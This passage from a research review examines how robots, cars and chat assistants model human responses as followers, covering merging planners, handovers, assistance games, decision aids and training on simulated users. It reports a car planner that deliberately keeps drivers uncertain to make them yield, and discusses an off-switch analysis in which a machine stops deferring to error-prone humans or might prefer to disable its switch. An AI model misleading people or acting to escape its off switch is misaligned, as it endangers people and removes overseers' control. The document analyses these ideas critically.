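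| Effect of the planner on | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's distance travelled | F(1, 599) = 97.7, p < 0.001 | F(1, 599) = 25.9, p < 0.001 |
| Car's reward | F(1, 599) = 21.0, p < 0.001 | F(1, 599) = 19.8, p < 0.001 |
| Collisions | F(1, 599) = 8.6, p = 0.003 | F(1, 599) = 75.2, p < 0.001 |

On both roads, participants made less progress against the new planner than against the other two. It had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car (p = 0.87). Participants also rated it harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. Noise alone did not preserve the car's influence, probably because people could still recognise the plan despite the small variations.

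These tests compare averages over all the meetings, so they show that the new planner had more influence overall but don't directly test whether its influence declined more slowly. Sagheb and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one machine with one person at a time, and that the computation becomes intractable with more people.

### The objection that this misleads people

Roboticists usually try to make a robot's intentions easy to read. In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues propose the opposite and say that a robot may "mislead" people to keep its influence. They point out that human drivers never repeat an action exactly.

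That comparison supports varied timing better than it supports belief entropy. A driver who can't tell exactly when a car will move over loses a little convenience, but one who can't tell whether it will try to avoid hitting him lacks information he needs for his safety. If the car would always pull back, he also yields because he falsely believes it might not. The car can benefit from this belief without carrying out any threat, but every driver who holds his speed gets evidence against it. To restore the doubt, the car then has to behave, at least some of the time, like one that gives no weight to avoiding a crash.

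Unpredictability helps a machine only when it makes people give way. In the merging game it does, because a driver who is unsure what the machine will do brakes. But Karabag and colleagues' car lost payoff when people could not tell how often it would stop, because those who were unsure could go ahead and rely on its emergency brake.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, who include members of the earlier teams, report that the unpredictable planners reduced safety margins and made people trust them less. Their own planner estimates where the driver would place the car on a scale from assertive to defensive, and minimises

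β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

The influence cost rises when the driver comes to see the car as easy to exploit, and the trust cost rises when the car behaves erratically. A separate constraint protects performance in the current merge. The planner merged about as well as the unpredictable planners, and participants trusted it significantly more. This addresses people's discomfort more than the deception, because the planner still steers what the driver believes about it, and a higher trust rating doesn't make that belief more accurate.

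### A robot that insists, then gives way

A robot can also influence people because it has information they lack. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot works better facing the door, because its sensor then has a clear view. The person doesn't know this and prefers to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

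Nikolaidis and colleagues' bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that a person follows one plan at a time and remembers only the last few steps. If the robot has been following a different plan, the person switches to it with probability α, called the person's adaptability. The robot starts by insisting on its own plan and estimates α from the person's response. Suppose it initially considers α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. If the person refuses to switch, its mean estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and after a second refusal to 0.17. Once the estimate is low enough, the robot switches to the person's plan.

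The length of the memory matters. With a memory of one step, the robot and the person behaved like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side in 23% of the runs in a pilot study. This happened because the robot mistook a person who had returned to his original plan for one who was adapting. The researchers then used a memory of three steps.

In an online experiment with 69 people, 57% of those who worked with the adaptive robot switched to its plan. With a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles in training, 26% switched (p = 0.036). A third robot never gave way, so everyone had to switch to finish the task. Participants found it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot (p = 0.048), though they were not significantly less satisfied. The adaptive robot thus kept some of the benefit of leading and lost less trust, though the evidence comes from two short trials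 with videos and buttons.

When the robot gave way to people, most of them still did not follow its plan the next time. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected that people who saw the robot adapt would trust it more and so be more willing to follow it. In a second experiment with 43 people, trust did rise among those who had refused to switch, but only 13% of them switched in the second part. Overall, 47% followed the robot's plan in the first part and 53% in the second, which is not a significant change.

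In a third experiment, 58 people did the table task with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where the robot and the person had to pass on opposite sides. Of those who had refused to follow the robot with the table, 79% also refused in the hallway, while only half of those who had followed it did so again. Some of the refusers may just have been stubborn, but others said they had learned from the table task. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

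The model treats adaptability, α, as a fixed trait, and the robot estimated it from scratch for the second task. The comments suggest that α depends partly on what the person has learned about the robot. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspect that people become less willing to adapt as they come to believe that the robot will adapt to them.

Influence may last longer if people learn why the robot's plan is better. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled people who gradually learn what a robot can do. Their robot chooses between an action that reveals its abilities and the best action given what the person knows so far. This approach led to significantly better teamwork than policies that assumed people would adapt completely. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) note in their overview of this work, *Mathematical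 Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, that such a robot may even teach its partner something by failing on purpose. Unlike a belief-entropy planner, which loses influence when people understand it, this robot gains influence.

### Followers who learn from their payoffs

In theory, a follower who learns need not be hard to lead. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a leader who plays the same game many times against a no-regret learner. Over time, such a learner's average payoff is at least close to what he would have got by playing the best single reply every time. He can achieve this by trying replies and shifting towards those that have worked well, without seeing the leader's plan or working out her aims.

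Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can get almost her full Stackelberg payoff per round, whatever no-regret method the learner uses. She plays her usual commitment, shifted slightly so that the reply she wants is better for him than any other by a fixed margin. Every time he chooses something else, he loses at least that margin. A no-regret learner can therefore do so in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as play continues. The proof assumes that dropping any one of his replies would sometimes leave him worse off. Like *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), it does not rely on the learner to break ties in the leader's favour.

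The theorem applies to a leader who keeps to her commitment, so it is consistent with the drivers who stopped yielding. In the merging game, no-regret drivers would learn to brake for a car that really went ahead more than 15% of the time, and to keep speed if the car always pulled back. But the car that went ahead would sometimes crash while drivers were learning.

Deng and colleagues also asked whether the leader can do better than her Stackelberg payoff. She can't if the learner has only two replies, as in the merging game, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. She also can't if the learner has no "swap regret", meaning he could not have gained much by replacing one of his replies with another everywhere he used it. But many standard learning methods mostly choose the reply with the best total payoff so far, and a leader can exploit this to beat her Stackelberg payoff. The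 table gives a simplified version of their example, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment gives the leader 0 on average. Suppose instead that she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, Left builds up a small lead over Right, while Middle falls 500 points behind. After the switch, Left loses its lead within a few rounds and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now his best reply, but its total takes the rest of the game to catch up. The leader gets 2 in nearly every round of the second half and averages about 0.99. The learner averages about 0, although Middle would have given him 1 in each of those rounds.

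The guarantee weakens when the leader faces more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than her Stackelberg payoff. The learners' choices can become correlated, whereas the standard model assumes that they settle into a Nash equilibrium with each other. A car merging into dense traffic usually has to interact with more than one driver.

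These results all concern the long run and don't establish how many meetings people need. Nobody has shown that drivers learn by no-regret rules. In the 2022 experiment, people changed their behaviour within 12 meetings on each road.

### The slower side leads

A commitment also has to last long enough for the other side to learn it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* shows that when both sides keep adjusting, the one that changes more slowly becomes the leader. The fast side has time to reach its best response before the slow side changes again. The slow side can foresee this response and choose accordingly.

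If a spam filter stays the same for months, its owner leads, and spammers write whatever gets past it. But if the owner retrains it every few hours while spammers change their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. The spammers then lead, because their success depends on how their next messages change the filter. Similarly, drivers for ride-sharing companies have sometimes logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

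Both sides can be better off when people lead than when the institution does. In one example, an institution predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. Suppose the features' true effect has size 1. If the institution leads, people shift by the full 2 units, and the institution gives the features less weight to compensate. People's predictions rise by 0.4 on average, and the institution's loss rises by 0.4. If people lead, they shift by 1 unit, because a bigger shift would make the institution give the features even less weight. Their predictions then rise by 0.5 on average, and the institution's loss rises by 0.25.

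The proofs require well-behaved loss functions and one side that adapts much faster than the other, and the simulations ran for 50,000 periods, so the results apply to traffic only by analogy. Within one merge, a car that replans every tenth of a second is the faster side, and a driver who holds his speed leads. Over months the roles can reverse if a company keeps the same software on the road while drivers get used to it, because the company then chooses the rule that drivers will learn.

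## Robots and advisers that share the person's goal

When a robot hands someone a mug to put on a shelf, they share the goal of getting it there without strain, so the person has no reason to bluff or hide what he wants. But the robot still moves first, and how well its move works depends on how the person responds.

### Handing over a mug

Dragan describes an experiment in which people took an object from a robot and put it down in a set place. People tend to choose the grasp that is most comfortable when they take the object, even if they later have to twist their arm or change their grip. The robot therefore predicts this greedy grasp for each way it could hold out the object, then picks the way for which the grasp will also be comfortable when the person puts the object down.

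The table gives illustrative costs for a mug, with higher numbers for more strain.

| Robot offers | Person takes | Strain now | Strain at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle or rim | Handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Handle or rim | Rim | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Side only | Side | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A robot that expects the person to plan perfectly offers the handle and rim, and expects a total of 4 (lower is better). The person grabs the handle, and the total is 7. A robot that expects the person to choose greedily offers the side, and the total is 5. The robot and the person share the same goal, but the person is still worse off when the robot wrongly predicts how they will respond.

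In a user study, the robot improved people's grasps. The robot is influencing people, as in the driving case, but this influence is easier to accept because the robot acts to reduce the person's own discomfort.

A robot handing over an object needs to know what the person receiving it finds comfortable. Bestick, Pandya and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers* that in earlier work they had simply chosen a measure of discomfort that seemed reasonable. That measure might be wrong even for an average person, and more so for someone with an injury. Their newer robot learns the measure from the grasps people choose, using the logit formula. In simulations with a two-jointed arm, a robot that chose the most informative handovers learned faster than one that always offered the handover it currently estimated to be most comfortable, but it caused some extra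 discomfort along the way.

### When replanning is enough

The route-planning study described earlier shows how well a robot can perform with a plainly wrong model of the person. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave each team five or six tasks at different places on a screen. Some tasks needed both partners at once. All the robots assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan from then on, but they differed in how soon they detected that the person had departed from it.

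One robot kept its original plan unless it became unworkable. Another made a new plan each time the person reached a task, which cut the average time by 0.52 seconds. A third predicted the person's next task from their direction of movement and replanned before they got there. This saved a further 0.47 seconds, even though the prediction was wrong 27% of the time. These figures come from 196 of the 234 people recruited, because the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or had technical errors.

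Liu, Hamrick and colleagues suggest that quick replanning limits the harm from assuming optimal behaviour, because each new plan starts from what the person has done. The harm was also limited because a wrong prediction in the puzzle led only to a short detour, whereas the car that kept predicting that the driver ahead would accelerate had to brake hard.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Replanning was not enough in a game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a counter for 20 points. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks can block each other.

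Many game-playing programs train only by playing with copies of themselves and first play with humans when they are tested. Carroll and colleagues argue that this is much safer in competition than in cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, the program would get 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it plays for the 8 points that a perfect partner would make possible, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

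The same thing can happen in the kitchen when a soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the program serves the soup, but the person is already heading for a plate. A program planned around optimal play predicts that he will turn round, so it also goes to fetch a plate.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players. They then trained a cooking agent with this imitation as its partner and compared it with agents that had learned only with other agents. The test partner was a second imitation, based on separate recordings. The agents that had learned without human data scored very well with agents like themselves but far worse with the test partner. The agent trained with an imitation did much better with the test partner.

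Experiments with real people showed the same pattern less strongly. The agent trained on human data scored higher in most kitchens, but the difference was significant in only some. Its model of human play was of some use even though it predicted real people much less accurately than simulated ones.

A planner that recomputed the best joint plan after every step also did badly with the imitated person, largely because its plans depended on him moving optimally. A planner given an exact model of its test partner did well, but with an imitation based on other recordings it could do much worse, because the two cooks got stuck. This planner treated each prediction as certain. The agent that learned by trial and error used the same kind of imperfect imitation and did better.

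Researchers have since tried training agents with a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that these partners must differ in their tastes as well as in their ways of playing well. In its example, a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup. The agent, whose training partners all played for the highest score, adds onions and ruins it.

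In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. The paper reports that, in one kitchen, only the agent from a method called CoMeDi scored higher than the average of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). This is encouraging, but one narrow result in one kitchen doesn't settle much. These studies also tend to pair people with each agent only briefly. In *CooT* (2025), for example, each participant plays a single game with each of seven agents in each kitchen, which leaves little time for people to change their habits around a partner.

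### Goals that only the person knows

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, who both know how to score, a household robot may not know whether its owner wants soup or a sandwich. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, which depends on a number or set of numbers, θ, that only the person knows. The machine starts with a belief about θ and updates it as it watches the person.

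Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the machine were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why the person may do better by acting differently. A paperclip is worth θ to him and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the machine treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. He first makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

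Suppose θ is 0.49, so he slightly prefers staples. If he makes two staples, he gains 1.02. A machine that assumes he made what he liked best infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to him. If he instead makes one of each, he gains only 1, but the machine infers that he values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses him 0.02 on his own items but gains him 4.1 on the machine's.

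The leader-follower structure arises here because the designers have fixed how the machine learns, and the person, who knows this, responds best by teaching. A machine designed to account for this should interpret his choices differently. In the solution to the example, he makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the machine infers from that choice that θ is in this range. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of just doing the task.

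One experiment used simulated people who steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest. A teacher also visited other good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen objectives, the robot did significantly better after lessons from the teacher. It learned best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. If it expected perfection, many different objectives would have produced the same path, so the person could not show the robot which one he meant.

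These solutions assume an idealized person who, even if two ways of teaching are equally good, has settled on the same one as the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both with an agreed strategy.

### A best response that saves computing time

Solving an assistance game takes a lot of computation because the machine has to compute what the person would do under every possible objective. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the person's best response to shorten the calculation.

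In the cooking game, a person and a robot each have three options per turn: add one of two ingredients or do nothing. If there are three possible recipes, there are 3³ = 27 rules that assign the person an action for each recipe. Combined with the robot's three options, that makes 81 possibilities per step. Any plan the robot considers already includes its reaction to whatever the person does, so the program can work out the person's best action for each recipe and discard the other rules. That leaves three possibilities per step, one for each of the robot's options.

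With three recipes, Malik and colleagues' method cut the computing time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11. With four, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. Like the 2016 car planner, the new method nests the follower's maximisation inside the leader's. It can also use a quantal response in place of the exact best response.

In some solutions, the person subtly teaches the robot his goal through his actions. Suppose he wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, both of which contain bread and meat. He starts with tomatoes if he wants soup. If he wants a sandwich, he does nothing for a turn, because adding bread would help make it but leave the robot unsure which meal he wants. The robot understands the pause because it expects him to be teaching.

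Someone making a sandwich without trying to teach the robot adds bread. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the person and robot made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the person taught as the theory predicts. The success rate fell to about 70% when he chose sensibly but as if he were cooking alone, and to about 40% when he also made random errors. These are averages over robots with different assumptions about his rationality. A small pilot study gave some sign that people do teach robots, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

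### Teachers who don't teach as expected

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply do the task, and pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the machine. They ask whether it is worse for a machine to treat a literal person as pedagogic or a pedagogic person as literal.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching the robot would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is allowed, then sees the person walk on the pavement. If it assumes he is literal, the probability falls to one third. If it assumes he is teaching, the probability falls to zero, even though he may have chosen the pavement at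 random.

Milli and Dragan proved that expecting too much teaching is never the better mistake. Write U(person, machine) for the payoff they share, with L for literal, T for a person who teaches and also for a machine that expects teaching. Then

U(T, T) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, T)

A teacher does at least as well with a machine that expects teaching as with a literal one, because the machine that expects teaching is the best response to a teacher. With a literal machine, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because the teacher adapts his behaviour to the machine. A literal person does at least as well with a literal machine as with one that expects teaching, because the literal machine is the best response to a literal person. Pairing a teacher with a literal machine therefore ranks second at worst, and pairing a literal person with a machine that expects teaching ranks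 last.

They then used recordings of 60 people moving around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible objectives. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach.

The two mistakes ranked as predicted, and the difference between them was significant. Unexpectedly, the literal machine also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. In simulation, the machine that modeled people as teachers had done better with teachers, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

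Part of the reason was that some people in the teaching group did not teach much. The teaching model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the machine that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal machine's accuracy hardly changed. But the machine that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%, so the mixture can't explain the whole result. People also departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

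A more accurate model of the teachers did not help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting a person's choices but worse for inferring what the person wants. In their example, two models are applied to the same nine observations. The first makes the observed choices four times as probable as the second does, but a machine that uses the first to infer the objectives gives the true ones a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% when it uses the second.

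The advice to interpret people literally is sound when the machine can't tell how they are behaving, but it can slow the machine's learning. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), an earlier paper from Berkeley, notes that people learn from one another faster when one teaches and the other expects it, and takes this as a reason to let robots take part in the same kind of exchange. This could well help when the user has learned how the robot works.

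### Whether to ask first

A machine that is unsure what someone wants can also ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this choice to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to both of them, and being switched off is worth 0, but only the person knows U.

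Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 7, because he will stop the bad action and allow the good one. The machine gains 3 by letting him control the switch. It needs no separate rule requiring it to obey, since his decision gives it information about what it is trying to achieve.

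Now suppose he makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10e, which is 3 − 10e more than acting without him. This advantage disappears at e = 0.3, and above that the machine does better by acting. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the machine defers only as long as he is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. For example, if it is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops deferring when his error rate passes 5%.

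For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. P(C) is the probability that he overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and his decision depends closely on U. The second term is what the machine would lose if he overruled it at random.

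They give the example of a car driving a toddler to nursery school. The car knows what it should do and the child doesn't understand the switch, so it would be irresponsible to offer it to the child. That is reasonable for a toddler, but a machine could wrongly put an adult in the same category, or be too confident about what the adult wants.

They model human error with the logit formula, which can underestimate error here, as it did for the driver looking at a phone, because a person may misjudge a complicated harmful action however much is at stake. The machine also gains nothing by asking someone who approves everything without reading it. In the example, waiting for him is worth 7 − 3 = 4, the same as acting at once, so if asking takes any time, the machine is better off not asking.

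A less certain machine has more reason to wait, but one that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is also less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's rationality. The original result also depends on the switch being the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn about U another way, it might prefer to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

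### Building houses together

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design. They gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point each time either does so incorrectly.

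"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" keeps a model of the person fixed and trains the assistant to find the best response to it, so the machine is the follower during training. In a simulated house-building task, a standard learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts what the person will do and which blocks will earn points, and a separate search program uses these predictions to plan.

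| | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With standard method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

In these tests, Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants by using a model of the person that combined imitation with planning. This model did not assume a perfectly rational person or rely on imitation alone.

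The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It could learn from corrections too. After it had built the walls too high, a player broke one block. The assistant inferred that the player wanted lower walls and removed the other blocks at that height, though nobody had programmed this response.

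This is good evidence that a machine can help people without assuming that they are ideal teachers. Minecraft is a favourable setting because each block is either right or wrong and the player can see and undo mistakes. The modelled person reacts to the blocks in front of him but doesn't change his habits as he gets to know the assistant. A real player might start to leave whole walls to the assistant or place a few blocks just to show it what he wants.

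### Advice that counts on a sensible reply

Decision aids leave the final decision to a person. A program estimates, for example, whether a loan will be repaid or an X-ray shows disease. Its designers choose what to show the person, and the value of that choice depends on how the person responds.

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) study a person who either accepts a program's recommendation or solves the case alone. They argue for training the program to maximise the team's expected result, and for this they assume that the person chooses sensibly between the two.

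A less accurate program can be the better choice when a person decides whether to accept its advice. Suppose he gets 90% of cases right when he works them out himself. Program A is right in 90 of 100 cases and reports the same confidence in all of them, so the team gets 90 right whether he accepts its advice or not. Program B is always right in 60 cases and right 70% of the time in the other 40, and it shows which group each case belongs to. It gets only 88 right on its own, but if he accepts its advice on the 60 and works out the other 40 himself, the team gets 96 right.

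The advantage depends on him checking the doubtful cases. If he accepts a share z of them unchecked, the team gets 96 − 8z right. If he accepts more than three quarters of them unchecked, he would do better with program A. In experiments on real datasets, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that training a program for the team could raise the team's expected payoff, but they calculated these gains from their model of the person's choices.

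People often don't respond as a leader-follower model assumes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust a program. The explanations made people more likely to accept the program's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations meant to make people check recommendations more carefully may therefore have the opposite effect.

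Experts also have trouble using an AI's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, but information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent of their judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray.

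The second error, treating the AI's assessment as independent of the doctor's own, can make a doctor overconfident. Suppose disease and health are equally likely at first, and a radiologist's reading of the image makes disease three times as likely as health. The AI gives the same odds. If the two assessments were independent, the combined odds would be nine to one, or a 90% chance of disease. If both are based on the same shadow on the lung, the AI has added no information and the chance is still 75%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have the radiologist use the AI's prediction.

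In later work, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) stopped assuming a particular rule for how people respond. Their *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* measures how accurate people's decisions are at each level of AI confidence they are shown, and uses the results to decide which cases to automate and what to show people in the rest. The designer doesn't need to know whether people distrust the AI, overrate themselves or stop making an effort, because the measured accuracy already reflects all three.

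In an online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Almost all the benefit came from the automation, and very little from showing people the prediction.

Measuring responses removes the need for a theory of how people err, but it still assumes that people will respond the same way under the new policy. Someone who used to see both easy and hard cases would now see only hard ones. They might take more care with them, or tire sooner and start to accept whatever the screen shows.

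## Chat assistants trained and tested on models of the user

A chat assistant, like a merging car, acts first and then gets a response. It sends an answer, and the user writes back, gives up or clicks a thumbs-up. Developers seldom call this a leader-follower game, but their training methods can build in the same assumption.

### A test for the assumption

A chat assistant's design implicitly makes the leader-follower assumption if developers optimise the assistant's outputs for what happens after the user replies, and a fixed model supplies those replies. The model can be a classifier or a language model playing the user, and it doesn't have to give best responses, as long as it stays the same while real users get to know the assistant.

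Ordinary preference training doesn't meet the first condition. Annotators compare two answers to the same message, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators judge the answers but don't reply to them, so nothing the user might do next affects the training. Preference-training methods named after Stackelberg treat two models, not the user, as leader and follower. Examples include the methods in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) and the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

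Grading answers one at a time gives an assistant little reason to ask questions, because a complete draft looks more helpful than a question about what the draft should contain, even if the user then has to correct it three times. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this by rewarding each answer based on the conversation that follows.

### Looking ahead in a conversation

CollabLLM meets both conditions. It trains an assistant in four steps:

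1. The assistant writes several possible answers to the user's latest message.
2. A user simulator, a program that plays the user, continues the conversation from each answer. Here it is the language model GPT-4o-mini, which has a goal that the assistant can't see and instructions to write like the user so far.
3. The program scores each simulated conversation as a whole.
4. The average score of the conversations that follow an answer becomes that answer's reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

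For an answer m and a simulated continuation f, the score is

S(m, f) = task success + engagement − min(λ × length, 1)

Task success could be measured by whether the final code passes its tests. A second language model rates engagement, and the last term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot (λ here sets the size of the penalty, not the user's precision). The assistant learns to choose m to maximise the average of S. This is the leader's problem with a language model in place of the follower's best response. The simulation stops after a few turns to save computation, and Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead was a good compromise.

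In one CollabLLM example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote the code at once and, without asking, made it delete common words. The simulated user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The CollabLLM version first asked what the user wanted, and its code passed every test. A judge shown only the first answers rated the immediate code higher, but the reward that accounted for later turns was clearly higher for the question.

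Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM from a small Llama model and compared it with the original Llama model instructed to ask questions. The table shows results with simulated users for one of four training variants.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
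| Maths: correct answer | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Success rates stayed low in absolute terms. Interactivity ratings rose much more. For documents, they went from 62 out of 100 for the model instructed to ask questions to 92 for the trained model. This gain is less surprising because the training reward included a similar rating.

CollabLLM was also tested with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report that it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, though some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. A version trained only on coding showed a similar weakness on a set of general questions. It failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, up from 10% for the original model, though it also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous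 ones, up from 16%.

The value of a clarifying question depends on how the user replies. Suppose the user is satisfied half the time when the assistant writes a draft without asking anything. Asking first raises this to 90% if the user answers fully and leaves it at 50% otherwise, but the extra turn is as bad for the user as a 20-point drop in that rate. If the user answers fully with probability q, asking is worth 0.3 + 0.4q, which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above one half. Asking appears to be worth 0.7 with a simulator that always answers fully, but it is worth only 0.46 with people who do so 40% of the time, so for them the assistant should write the draft without asking.

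### Role-play or real conversations

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and learning method, changing only the simulated user. Some simulators were ordinary language models instructed to play a user. Another was the same kind of model, further trained on what real users had typed in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

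The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original. WildBench is a benchmark of real requests from WildChat, and other language models judged the assistants' answers against checklists. In the human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better answer at every turn.

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
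|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing model, varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

People therefore could not detect any gain from training against plain role-play. They also preferred the assistant trained on the more realistic simulator to the one trained on role-play in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Koster and colleagues' sharing rule won a similar majority over its rival trained on simulated maximisers.

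The role-play assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with the simulator it was trained on, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought it much improved. With the simulator based on real users, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues explain this by treating the user as the environment the assistant acts in. Role-playing models reply predictably and cooperatively, so the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. The difference between the two assistants was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where success depends less on the conversation.

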